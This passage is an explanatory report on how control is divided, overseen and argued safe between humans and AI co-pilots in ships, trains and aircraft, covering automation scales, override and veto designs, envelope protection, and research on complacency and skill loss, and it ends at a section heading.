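# Human and AI co-pilot systems in ships, trains and aircraft: dividing control, overseeing it and proving it safe

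## What an AI co-pilot is and what it joins in the cockpit, on the bridge and in the train cab

An AI co-pilot is a system that shares the task of operating a vehicle with a human, by advising, monitoring or acting, and that uses at least some learned components. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers are developing AI co-pilots for ships, trains and aircraft, where people and older automation already divide the work. That division differs considerably between the three sectors, and collision avoidance, a task common to all of them, illustrates the differences.

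### Who avoids a collision today

Two pilots split the work in an airliner. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by setting targets for the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches that path, usually works the radio, and speaks up when the aircraft departs from the plan. For most of a commercial flight, an air traffic controller on the ground keeps aircraft apart. If that fails, the crew's last safeguard is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates when each will come closest and, less than a minute before that point, instructs the crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict. The pilot flying then follows the instruction, or on some aircraft types lets the autopilot follow it, even if the controller has just given a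 different one.

No traffic controller directs a ship on the open sea. The officer of the watch runs the bridge on behalf of the master, who commands the ship but can't always be on the bridge. The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, by hearing and by all other available means, and at night a second seafarer normally stands on the bridge as lookout. A radar plotting aid calculates how close another vessel will pass, and when. The officer works out which vessel has to give way, alters course or speed, and calls the master if in doubt.

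A train driver cannot steer, so the only way to avoid another train is to stop short of it. Most of the work of keeping trains apart happens outside the cab, where the signalling system detects which stretches of track are occupied and keeps other trains out of them. The driver obeys the signals, and a separate system, automatic train protection (ATP), brakes the train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance. But the signalling may not detect a car stuck on a level crossing, in which case the driver has to see it and brake. This is often too late, because a fast train needs more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead.

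In all three sectors, the equipment deals with hazards that give it a signal it can detect: a transponder reply, a strong radar echo or an occupied section of track. People watch for the rest, such as a glider without a transponder, a small wooden boat or a person on the line. Developers are designing many of their machine-learning components to detect these remaining hazards. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual traffic detection, visual landing and runway incursion detection among the concrete uses of machine learning in flight, all of which are forms of computer vision.

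### Written rules and learned behaviour

TCAS is conventional automation. Engineers specified when it should issue an instruction, programmers wrote code to match, and a tester can trace any instruction back to a line in the specification. By contrast, developers usually use supervised learning to build a camera system that spots other aircraft. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the method in its concept paper of March 2024. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, a cost function measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what a light aircraft looks like against broken cloud, and whatever the model has learned about that is in its parameters. EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so a component it covers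 does not keep learning in service.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) notes that the performance of AI systems depends heavily on training and operational data, and that requirements may not describe their behaviour fully. This changes what an engineer can check. The paper adds that operators may trust the outputs too much or too little.

Each sector has both kinds, at different stages of maturity:

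- In aircraft, the autopilot that holds an altitude is conventional. Visual traffic detection is learned.
- On ships, the autopilot that keeps a track is conventional. A camera system whose neural network picks out and classifies other vessels is learned.
- In trains, automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train by controlling traction and braking, is conventional in its present form. A neural network that recognises obstacles in camera images would be learned.

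Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, has tested prototypes for driverless main-line trains on one pilot train in the Czech Republic. Their specification includes a "perception component" that replaces the driver's eyes, but Europe's Rail does not say whether that component was trained on data or follows written rules. Descriptions of "intelligent" ships and trains often omit this detail, and it can't be inferred from the label alone.

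Most of the evidence on how people work with automation, and nearly all of the accident record, concerns conventional systems. Learned components have very little service history in critical functions. In 2024 EASA wrote that it would at first accept no such components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure would do the most harm. Lessons about how people monitor a machine or take back control from it probably carry over to AI co-pilots because they concern human behaviour, but this is still an inference. A learned component can fail on an input that looks ordinary to the crew, and crews used to older autopilots have had little practice with such failures.

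### Three scales of automation

Regulators and engineers describe the division of work with numbered scales, which differ by sector. The table shows three. EASA's sub-levels come from its 2024 concept paper, and Level 0 from its 2026 conference paper. The rail grades are the ones Europe's Rail uses. The ship degrees date from when the International Maritime Organization began reviewing how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships (IMO, 2018).

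| Scale | Step | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA AI Levels | 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Have no direct contact with the system |
| | 1A | Helps the user take in and interpret information | Decide and act |
| | 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Decide and act |
| | 2A (cooperation) | Selects and carries out actions under a predefined split of tasks | Oversee, and can override at any time |
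| | 2B (collaboration) | Works towards a shared goal, under a split of tasks that can change in real time | Oversee, and can override at any time |
| | 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguard the system from a remote position |
| | 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Take no part |
| Rail Grades of Automation (GoA) | 1 | ATP protects the train; the system may display driving advice | Driver in the cab drives |
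| | 2 | Drives and stops the train | Driver in the cab starts the automatic driving, checks the track ahead and takes over in emergencies |
| | 3 | Drives the train, including departure | Attendant on board may work the doors and can take over in emergencies |
| | 4 | Performs all functions | Nobody on board is competent to operate the train |
| IMO degrees of ship autonomy | 1 | Automates some processes and supports decisions | Seafarers on board operate the ship |
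| | 2 | Carries out commands from another location | Operators elsewhere control the ship; seafarers are also on board |
| | 3 | Carries out commands from another location | Operators elsewhere control the ship; no seafarers are on board |
| | 4 | Decides and acts by itself | Have no part in the decisions |

The numbers do not correspond from one block to the next because each scale uses different criteria. EASA sorts systems by who decides and who carries out the decision. The rail grades depend on which driving functions are automatic and which staff remain on the train. The ship degrees are mostly based on where the people are, and only the fourth depends on who decides.

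A GoA2 train shows the problem. ATO drives it while a driver watches and can take over, which in terms of authority looks like EASA's Level 2. But ATO of this kind is conventional software, and EASA did not design its levels for rule-based algorithms that regulators have already certified. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit logic and knowledge, but an ordinary autopilot would still fall outside it. A ship of the third degree raises a similar problem. It has no crew, but a person ashore may be steering it by hand over a data link, in which case less is automated on the ship than on the train with a driver in the cab.

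The scales also classify different things. EASA classifies a single application, so one aircraft could carry both a Level 1 advisory system and a Level 2 system. A Grade of Automation describes how a whole train runs, and an IMO degree describes a whole ship.

IMO has since moved away from its 2018 degrees of autonomy. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which is non-mandatory for now, defines an autonomous ship as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The applicant describes each mode of operation instead of assigning a numbered degree. The description covers which functions are autonomous and which are under remote control, whether a human or software performs each one, who supervises it, and whether those people and systems are on board or ashore. A ship may change mode between phases of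 a voyage. This approach separates where the people are from who decides, which the old degrees combined. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the new framework has four levels of autonomy, but the range it gives matches the 2018 degrees, and the definitions chapter of the adopted text contains no such levels.

The definition is broad, but IMO narrows it in the preamble. The Code applies to a ship when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. More automation alone is not enough. IMO wrote the Code to be technology neutral, so it applies regardless of how the technology works. An autonomous ship could therefore run entirely on conventional software, and an ordinary crewed ship could carry an AI co-pilot.

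The IMO defines equipment as "autonomous" if it determines control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and control actions include acquiring and analysing information. Read literally, this definition would cover even a camera system that identifies other vessels by itself and only reports them to the officer. It is not yet clear whether national administrations will read it that way. In every mode, a human master remains responsible for the ship.

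### Two controllers on one vehicle

A level or grade gives little detail about how human and machine combine from one second to the next. Under shared control, both act on the same control at the same time. The yaw damper on many airliners is a conventional example. It makes small rudder movements to stop the tail from swinging, while the pilot can also move the rudder with the pedals. Under traded control, human and machine take turns. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand has traded control, and so has a GoA2 driver who takes over from ATO.

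Under EASA's guidance for Level 2, which comes close to traded control, the same task may go to the user or the AI at different times, but never to both at once. In EASA's example of a descent, the AI manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot manages attitude and trim. These tasks are nominally separate, but they interact in flight because an aircraft gains speed when its nose drops. Each party therefore keeps disturbing what the other is trying to hold steady.

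### When the normal controller cannot continue

Engineers design any such arrangement for a limited set of conditions, such as place, weather, traffic and speed. The statement of those conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD for a camera that helps with the lookout might specify a minimum visibility and a maximum sea state. EASA uses "ODD" for the part that contains the learned model and "operational domain" for the system around it. IMO likewise gives each system on a ship its own ODD and the ship as a whole an "operational envelope".

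The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose fog takes the lookout camera outside its ODD. If radar and crew can still keep the ship within its envelope, the ship is in what the IMO calls a degraded state, and the voyage continues. If they cannot, the ship must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. If it leaves that state, the operator turns to contingency plans. In general, fallback is what a vehicle does when its normal controller, human or machine, can no longer continue.

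A vehicle's fallback options depend on its physics. In most failures, a train can simply brake to a stop. The rails hold its course while it brakes, it stays where it halts, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it. One exception is a burning train, which should generally not stop in a tunnel if it can still drive out.

A ship can slow down, but a large one keeps moving for a long way after its engine stops. As it slows, its rudder loses effect and wind and current carry it. It may drift for hours without harm far out at sea, but in a channel the crew may have only minutes to act. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power on its way out of Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge before the crew could regain control. An anchor helps only where the water is shallow enough and there is time for it to hold. No single fallback suits a whole voyage, and IMO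 asks for more than one independent fallback state during normal operation where the risk assessment calls for it.

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so a flight can only end safely with a landing. Even if every engine fails, somebody has to fly the aircraft as a glider. Over an ocean, the nearest runway may be hours away. Until the aircraft lands, the person or system that takes over must control it, navigate, watch the fuel and weather, talk to controllers and choose where to land. This takes most of the skill needed for normal operation.

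These differences affect the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an obstacle detector on a train, engineers might argue that it recognises a person on the track early enough within its ODD, and that the train brakes whenever the detector reports a fault. They would support the first claim with detection trials and the second with fault tests. They would still need to address faults that the detector does not report, but the argument about reported faults can end once the train has stopped. For a cockpit system, they must also specify who or what flies the aircraft after a reported fault, and give evidence that this person or system can fly it all the way to the runway.

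## How tasks and authority are divided

An automation level gives one number to a whole application, even if the machine does nearly all the work at one step and none at the next. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage has its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

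TCAS automates the first three stages, which end with the choice between a climb and a descent. Either the pilot or the autopilot carries out the fourth stage, flying the manoeuvre. When an autopilot holds an altitude, by contrast, the pilot chooses the altitude and the autopilot maintains it.

The model was meant to help designers choose how much to automate at each stage. Designers first consider how a choice affects the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, readiness to catch errors and skills. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add new coordination tasks. For example, an officer who no longer plots other ships' courses by hand has to check the machine's plot.

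The model describes how work is divided better than it predicts how people will behave under that division. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

### A collision-avoidance assistant, stage by stage

HiNAS Control is a navigation assistant for merchant ships. Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, has supplied it as standard on the group's new ships since 2023 and reports more than 500 orders. *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reported in April 2026 that DNV, a Norwegian classification society, had granted the system type approval. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and check compliance with them. A type approval covers a product rather than a single ship, so according to Avikus, shipyards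 can now install the system without further verification.

The table divides the system's work into the four stages. It is based on Avikus' *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance* and the company's brochure *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* (2025).

| Stage | HiNAS Control | Officer on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Combines infrared cameras, radar and the identification signals that ships broadcast | Keeps a lookout |
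| Analyse | Recognises vessels and obstacles, and warns of collision risk | Checks the warnings and looks for what the system has missed |
| Decide | Calculates a route that complies with the collision regulations | Keeps the final say |
| Act | Changes heading through the autopilot and engine speed through the bridge controls | Can override and steer by hand |

Avikus calls the system AI-powered but does not specify on its product page which parts it trained on data. The part that recognizes vessels in camera images was very probably trained. The part that calculates the route could be trained or follow written rules.

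The third stage is also less clear than the table suggests. Avikus writes on its product page that the system "automatically adjusts course and speed to prevent collisions". But when Avikus (2025) announced an earlier certificate for the design, DNV's regional manager spoke of ships with "decision support as mode of operation". In DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, decision support and supervised autonomy are separate modes. Avikus does not specify on the product page whether the officer must accept each avoidance manoeuvre before the ship turns or only has the chance to stop it.

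Another classification society might label the same product differently. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) uses almost the same four stages of monitoring, analysis, decision and action. It calls a function "smart" if the system monitors and analyses while people decide and act, and "semi-autonomous" if the system and people share the decision or the action. The society acknowledges that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous functions is fine, and it puts both under the class notation AUTONOMOUS. The notation also records where the supervisor is and whether supervision must be continuous, periodic or only as needed.

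According to Avikus, DNV assessed collision avoidance by checking the system's alarms, its display of navigational information and its control of the ship. Avikus does not mention in its account any trials of how well officers catch the system's mistakes, although the officer is the safeguard in every row of the table.

### Blending two commands

So far, officer and machine have taken turns at the rudder. Engineers can also combine their commands continuously:

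u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

Here u_human and u_machine are the human's and the machine's steering commands, u is the command that reaches the rudder, and a is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the human steers alone) to 1 (the machine steers alone).

Suppose an obstacle lies dead ahead. The officer orders 10 degrees of rudder to port, the machine orders 10 degrees to starboard, and a is 0.5. Counting starboard as positive:

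u = 0.5 × (−10°) + 0.5 × (+10°) = 0°

If the human and the AI steer equally hard in opposite directions to avoid an obstacle, and the system averages their commands, the rudder stays amidships and the ship holds its course towards the obstacle. Either command alone could have taken the ship clear. Averaging fails here because the safe courses pass on either side of the obstacle, and the course midway between them leads into it.

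A different share doesn't solve the problem. At a = 0.6 the rudder moves 2 degrees to starboard, a fifth of what the machine ordered, and the turn may come too late. At a = 0.8 the officer has almost no authority. Even if the officer turns the wheel hard over to port, which on many ships means 35 degrees, the ship turns slightly to starboard, because the rudder angle is 0.2 × (−35°) + 0.8 × (+10°) = +1°.

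Blending works well when the two commands do different jobs. *Boeing B-777* (2001), by the Boeing engineer Bartley, explains that the 777's flight computers add the yaw damper's rudder commands to the pilot's. Because the commands are summed rather than combined in a weighted average, the pilot's pedals keep their full effect. The damper makes small, quick corrections, while the pilot's inputs are larger and slower. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) describes a similar mix in helicopters winching at sea, where the pilot and flight control system work together throughout.

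Blending therefore suits tasks where the human and the AI are working toward the same result and every value between their commands is safe, such as steadying a hover or damping a roll. When the choice is between distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, or landing or going around, one of them must have priority, and it must be clear to both which one does.

Aircraft designers have also had to deal with conflicting inputs from two human pilots. Bartley notes that a mechanical link between the 777's two sets of controls prevents them. Some Embraer business jets have separate sidesticks instead. According to *A fly by wire future*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, a sound and a vibration warn the pilots if their inputs conflict, and either pilot can take priority by holding down a button for one second.

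### What happens when they disagree

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between human and machine is to let the machine only advise. A Japanese manoeuvring assistant, which the classification society ClassNK approved in principle in 2023, works out routes around other ships. MarineLink's *ClassNK Grants AIP for Maneuvering Assist System* (2023) reports that it offers at most two routes, each returning the ship to its original course line within an hour. The officer can reject a bad route before it does harm, but may also miss a useful one while looking elsewhere.

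Under consent before action, the machine prepares the manoeuvre and carries it out only if the human accepts. This saves the human some work, but the machine must wait for an answer, so this arrangement suits decisions that can wait, such as changing route to avoid bad weather two days ahead.

Under action unless vetoed, the machine announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the human objects. A ship therefore still turns if its officer has fallen asleep, but it also makes any wrong turn that nobody notices in time. The veto's usefulness depends on how much warning the human gets. Avikus advertises an alert three minutes before course changes. A ship at 15 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in that time, and the officer can check the radar and look out of the window. TCAS gives a crew less than a minute before the closest approach, and the pilot has to start the manoeuvre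 within seconds. If a machine flew such a manoeuvre by itself, the crew would have little time to decide whether to veto it.

Force feedback warns operators by making a control resist their input. In a 777, a motor pushes back on the wheel as the pilot rolls towards a preset bank angle. The pilot feels the warning without reading a display, and can push through the resistance. The same motors move the controls while the autopilot is flying, which Bartley says lets pilots monitor the autopilot at a glance.

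The last method is a hard limit on what the human can command. The human can command anything within the limit, and the computer ignores input beyond it. The best-known hard limits are in Airbus airliners.

### Airbus and Boeing

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally safe. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner whose flight control software protected the whole envelope. Airbus, like Boeing, used conventional software.

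In normal law, the standard mode of an Airbus flight control system, the computers limit the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to prevent a stall. They also limit speed, pitch, bank and load factor, and add thrust if the aircraft is running short of energy. The pilot cannot override these limits by pulling harder. Airbus says the protections survive any single failure but that some or all may be lost after certain combinations of failures. A crew can also remove protections deliberately by following a system procedure to switch off computers, which a pilot would not do by reflex.

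Boeing designed the 777 to discourage pilots from exceeding flight limits but not to prevent them from doing so. Bartley calls this envelope *protection*, as distinct from envelope *limiting*, which does prevent it. The 777 too can lose its protections. If enough equipment fails, for instance all sources of air data, the computers switch to a secondary mode without them.

The argument for hard limits is that they let pilots react quickly and simply. A pilot who meets terrain or a sudden downdraught can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the maximum performance the aircraft can safely deliver, without having to judge how hard to pull when fear makes judgement poor. On an aircraft with soft limits, the pilot must respect the warning in nearly every case and recognise the rare case where it should be ignored.

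In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers (1999) argued for the US Air Line Pilots Association that pilots need an override because designers cannot foresee everything. His main example is the A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software allowed braking with spoilers and reverse thrust only once it sensed enough weight on the wheels. Because the aircraft was skimming on water, the software sensed the weight too late, and the crew had no way to override it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software's restriction was a ground interlock and not a flight envelope limit, but the reasoning applies to both, since removing an override to prevent pilot errors can let design errors take their place.

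In Rogers's view, pilots should not be able to endanger the aircraft's structure, but in an emergency they should have a simple way to reach its real structural or aerodynamic limits. The dispute is partly about where those limits lie. Aviation Today (1999) reports that Airbus pilots cannot exceed the design load of 2.5 g, although a 50 per cent safety factor suggests that the structure could bear about 3.8 g.

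Overriding the 2.5 g load limit could help a pilot only at higher speeds, which narrows the disagreement. Lift grows roughly with the square of speed, so a wing can produce 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed (the square root of 2.5). On final approach, at about 1.3 times the stalling speed, the wing stalls at around 1.7 g, so the limit does not restrict the pilot. In faster flight, an override could allow a tighter pull-up, at the risk of damaging the aircraft.

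Airbus also cites the accident record in *Accident Rates*, where the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower for the newest generation of airliners than for the previous one, over more than 293 million flights to the end of 2025. The difference is strong evidence that the newer aircraft are safer in this respect, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from envelope protection, because they differ in other ways too. It also can't settle the argument with Boeing, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected types.

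Some designs fall in between. On the MD-90, Rogers writes, the throttles stop at a bar. A pilot who pushes through it gets more than 30,000 pounds of thrust per engine instead of the normal 25,000 or 28,000, still with overspeed protection. Such a gate is a good compromise where exceeding the normal limit is sometimes useful and not immediately dangerous, because a pilot can easily push through it in a hurry but is unlikely to do so by accident.

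All of these limits depend on quantities that sensors measure directly, and even those measurements can be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor. A hard limit based on a learned component would depend on even less reliable information, because a report of an aircraft ahead may be a neural network's interpretation of a few pixels, which is harder to confirm than an angle of attack that several sensors can measure. If the network can be wrong on an image that looks ordinary to the crew, they need a quick way to overrule it. This is an inference from conventional systems, since airliners have no service record with hard limits based on learned components.

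### Automatic docking with a crew on board

Crewed spacecraft normally dock with the International Space Station automatically, while the crew watches and can intervene. On SpaceX's Crew Dragon, conventional software flies the approach through a series of hold points. The astronauts follow it on their displays and can order the capsule to hold, back away or switch to manual flight. On the capsule's first crewed mission, in 2020, the crew tested manual control close to the station and then let the software complete the docking.

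In October 2021, the cosmonaut Anton Shkaplerov had to use the override and dock the Russian *Soyuz MS-19* by hand after trouble with the automatic approach.

Machine control with crew override works well for a spacecraft's final approach, for reasons that don't all apply to aircraft or ships. The approach is very slow, usually well under a metre per second, and nothing else nearby is moving unpredictably. Most importantly, the spacecraft can usually stop or back away while the crew and mission control work out what is wrong, so intervening does not commit the crew to finishing the manoeuvre by hand. Of ships, trains and aircraft, only trains come close to having this option.

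### A split that changes during the trip

The division of work can change during a journey. In the simplest case, designers fix the changes in advance. *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (Thibault, Mostacchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for an automatic train operation system that would drive trains without a driver between the depot and the station, and under a driver's supervision once they carry passengers. The change can happen while the train stands at a platform. DNV similarly allows a ship to use navigational decision support in some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy in others.

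Dynamic allocation, which researchers usually call adaptive automation, changes the division of tasks in response to events or the operator's workload or condition. The idea is old, and *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews its origins and methods for classifying an operator's state. Such methods use signals like heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. EASA's Level 2B, in which the division of tasks can change in real time, allows for the same approach with learned components.

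Shifting tasks between operator and assistant as workload changes is meant to give operators help when they need it. If a ship's officer is handling a radio call, an engine alarm and three crossing vessels at once, the assistant could take over speed control until the workload drops and then return it. In quiet periods the officer would do more by hand to stay alert and in practice. A fixed split can't do both, because one that suits busy periods leaves the officer too little to do in quiet ones.

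The main objection is that the operator must also keep track of who is doing which task. If four tasks can each be assigned to the human or the machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, compared with two or three in a scheme that changes only between phases of a journey. Each extra arrangement adds an opportunity for mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about which state the system is in. The changes also come when the operator is busiest and least able to keep track of them.

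Measuring workload adds its own errors. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an officer is overloaded in 20 of every 1,000 minutes, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but wrongly reports overload in 5 per cent of the others. It will report overload correctly 18 times and falsely 49 times, so nearly three-quarters of its reports will be false. If each report moved a task to the machine, most transfers would be unnecessary. Tasks could also move back and forth. When the machine takes a task, the officer's workload falls, so the machine gives the task back and the workload rises again.

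Designers can reduce these problems by allowing only a few ways to divide tasks, requiring a minimum time between changes, and letting the human request or approve each change. But approving changes is another task, and an overloaded officer may not have time for it. If the machine changes the division without approval, it also determines who has authority at that moment. EASA lists managing shared operational authority in new types of human-AI teaming among the main challenges for its machine-learning guidance.

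## Why people miss the errors of a machine they supervise

A supervisor can overrule a machine only after noticing that it is wrong. Even competent people often fail to notice, mainly because their attention fades, they rely too heavily on a system that is usually right, they have too little to do, and they lose the manual skills that would help them recognise a fault. Nearly all the evidence comes from conventional automation, and researchers have rarely tested whether the findings hold for crews with an AI co-pilot.

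### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the problems of supervising a machine follow from how designers divide the work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those tend to be the hard ones, such as handling an unforeseen fault. Automating the routine work also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for these harder tasks.

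Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where an experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Timing and a feel for how much to adjust deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for years may perform like a beginner. That person has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills.

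If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable. Checking a learned component is probably harder still. A ship's officer can compare a proposed course with the collision regulations, but cannot retrace how a neural network concluded that a patch of sea was empty.

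### Attention fades when little happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, by asking people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Drawing on this work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A watch on a ship's bridge commonly lasts four hours. On a long flight, the problem could get worse if one pilot watches alone while the other rests.

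Designers usually add an alarm to help people notice errors, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot may keep them level with steadily larger corrections. The crew sees normal flight until the autopilot reaches its limit.

### Relying on a system that is usually right

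In this field, complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested it with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design of what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults.

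Participants used a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software checked four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch any that the software missed. For one group, the software detected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

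After the fourth block, people with the alternating software caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. The group whose software had constant reliability did about as well in the first block but significantly worse in every later one. Within that group, people did not perform significantly differently whether the software detected 14 faults or only 9, so its consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults it detected. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

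When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected the failures very efficiently. With two other tasks to do, they apparently looked at the gauges too rarely to spot them. The participants were not professional pilots, and even the better software missed one fault in eight, far too many for an airliner's autopilot. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation is at least 99 per cent reliable, but did not test this.

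Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. This leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a boat that the system has not marked, and errors of commission, such as turning to avoid a vessel that the system has falsely reported. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and it also affected teams, so a second person on the bridge is not a complete safeguard.

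### Too little to do

Underload occurs when a task demands too little of a person to keep them engaged. The evidence for it is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings also differ on whether drivers look away from the road more. Cars are an imperfect guide to ships, trains and aircraft because traffic gives a driver more to watch than most pilots or officers have in mid-ocean.

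Giving a bored supervisor a second task may relieve the boredom, but in the complacency experiments the extra tasks drew participants' attention away from the gauges. A designer therefore has to find work that keeps the supervisor involved in the task the machine is doing.

### Losing the skill to catch a fault

Tests of airline pilots support part of Bainbridge's argument about skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

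In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that precision depended on practice and training. The two studies differ on how well hand-flying skills last without practice, but mental skills matter more for supervision. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position can't tell that the machine is steering to the wrong place. Short periods of automation appear harmless. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who handed a task to automation for ten minutes performed it no worse when they took it back.

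### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the machine fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014, several of them published the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that the claim is based on.

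The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by how many stages of the task the machine performed and how fully it performed them. It then calculated rank correlations between degree of automation and performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step.

- Routine performance rose with automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments.
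- Performance after people had to resume the task by hand fell, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments.
- Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, also fell, with an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments.

The loss was largest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. On a ship, this is the difference between marking another vessel on a screen and calculating a route around it. For this change, the correlation for resuming manual work was −0.90, but it came from only two experiments. The method also counted whether differences were statistically significant and ignored their size, so it gives the direction of the effect but not how much worse people become.

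Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The laboratory evidence for the trade-off is reasonably good, but the size of the effect among professional crews is uncertain.

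### When a better machine makes the pair no safer

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If no other safeguard catches the error:

uncaught errors per hour = machine errors per hour × probability that the human misses an error

Suppose a machine makes one error in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 5 per cent of them. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes one error in 10,000 hours, but the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees an error, misses 50 per cent:

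Before: 1/1,000 × 0.05 = 5 in 100,000 hours

After: 1/10,000 × 0.50 = 5 in 100,000 hours

If a machine makes a tenth as many errors but its supervisor misses ten times the share of them, the pair is no safer. These figures are illustrative, and no experiment described here measured a tenfold rise in misses. If the share missed rose only to 20 per cent, uncaught errors would fall to 2 in 100,000 hours, so improving the machine would still be worthwhile.

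The pilot in this example also gets less practice at catching errors. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet an error about every 15 months with the old machine, but only every twelve and a half years with the new one. An engineer who assumed that the pilot still missed only 5 per cent of errors would predict 5 uncaught errors in a million hours, a tenth of the true number.

### The move to supervised trains

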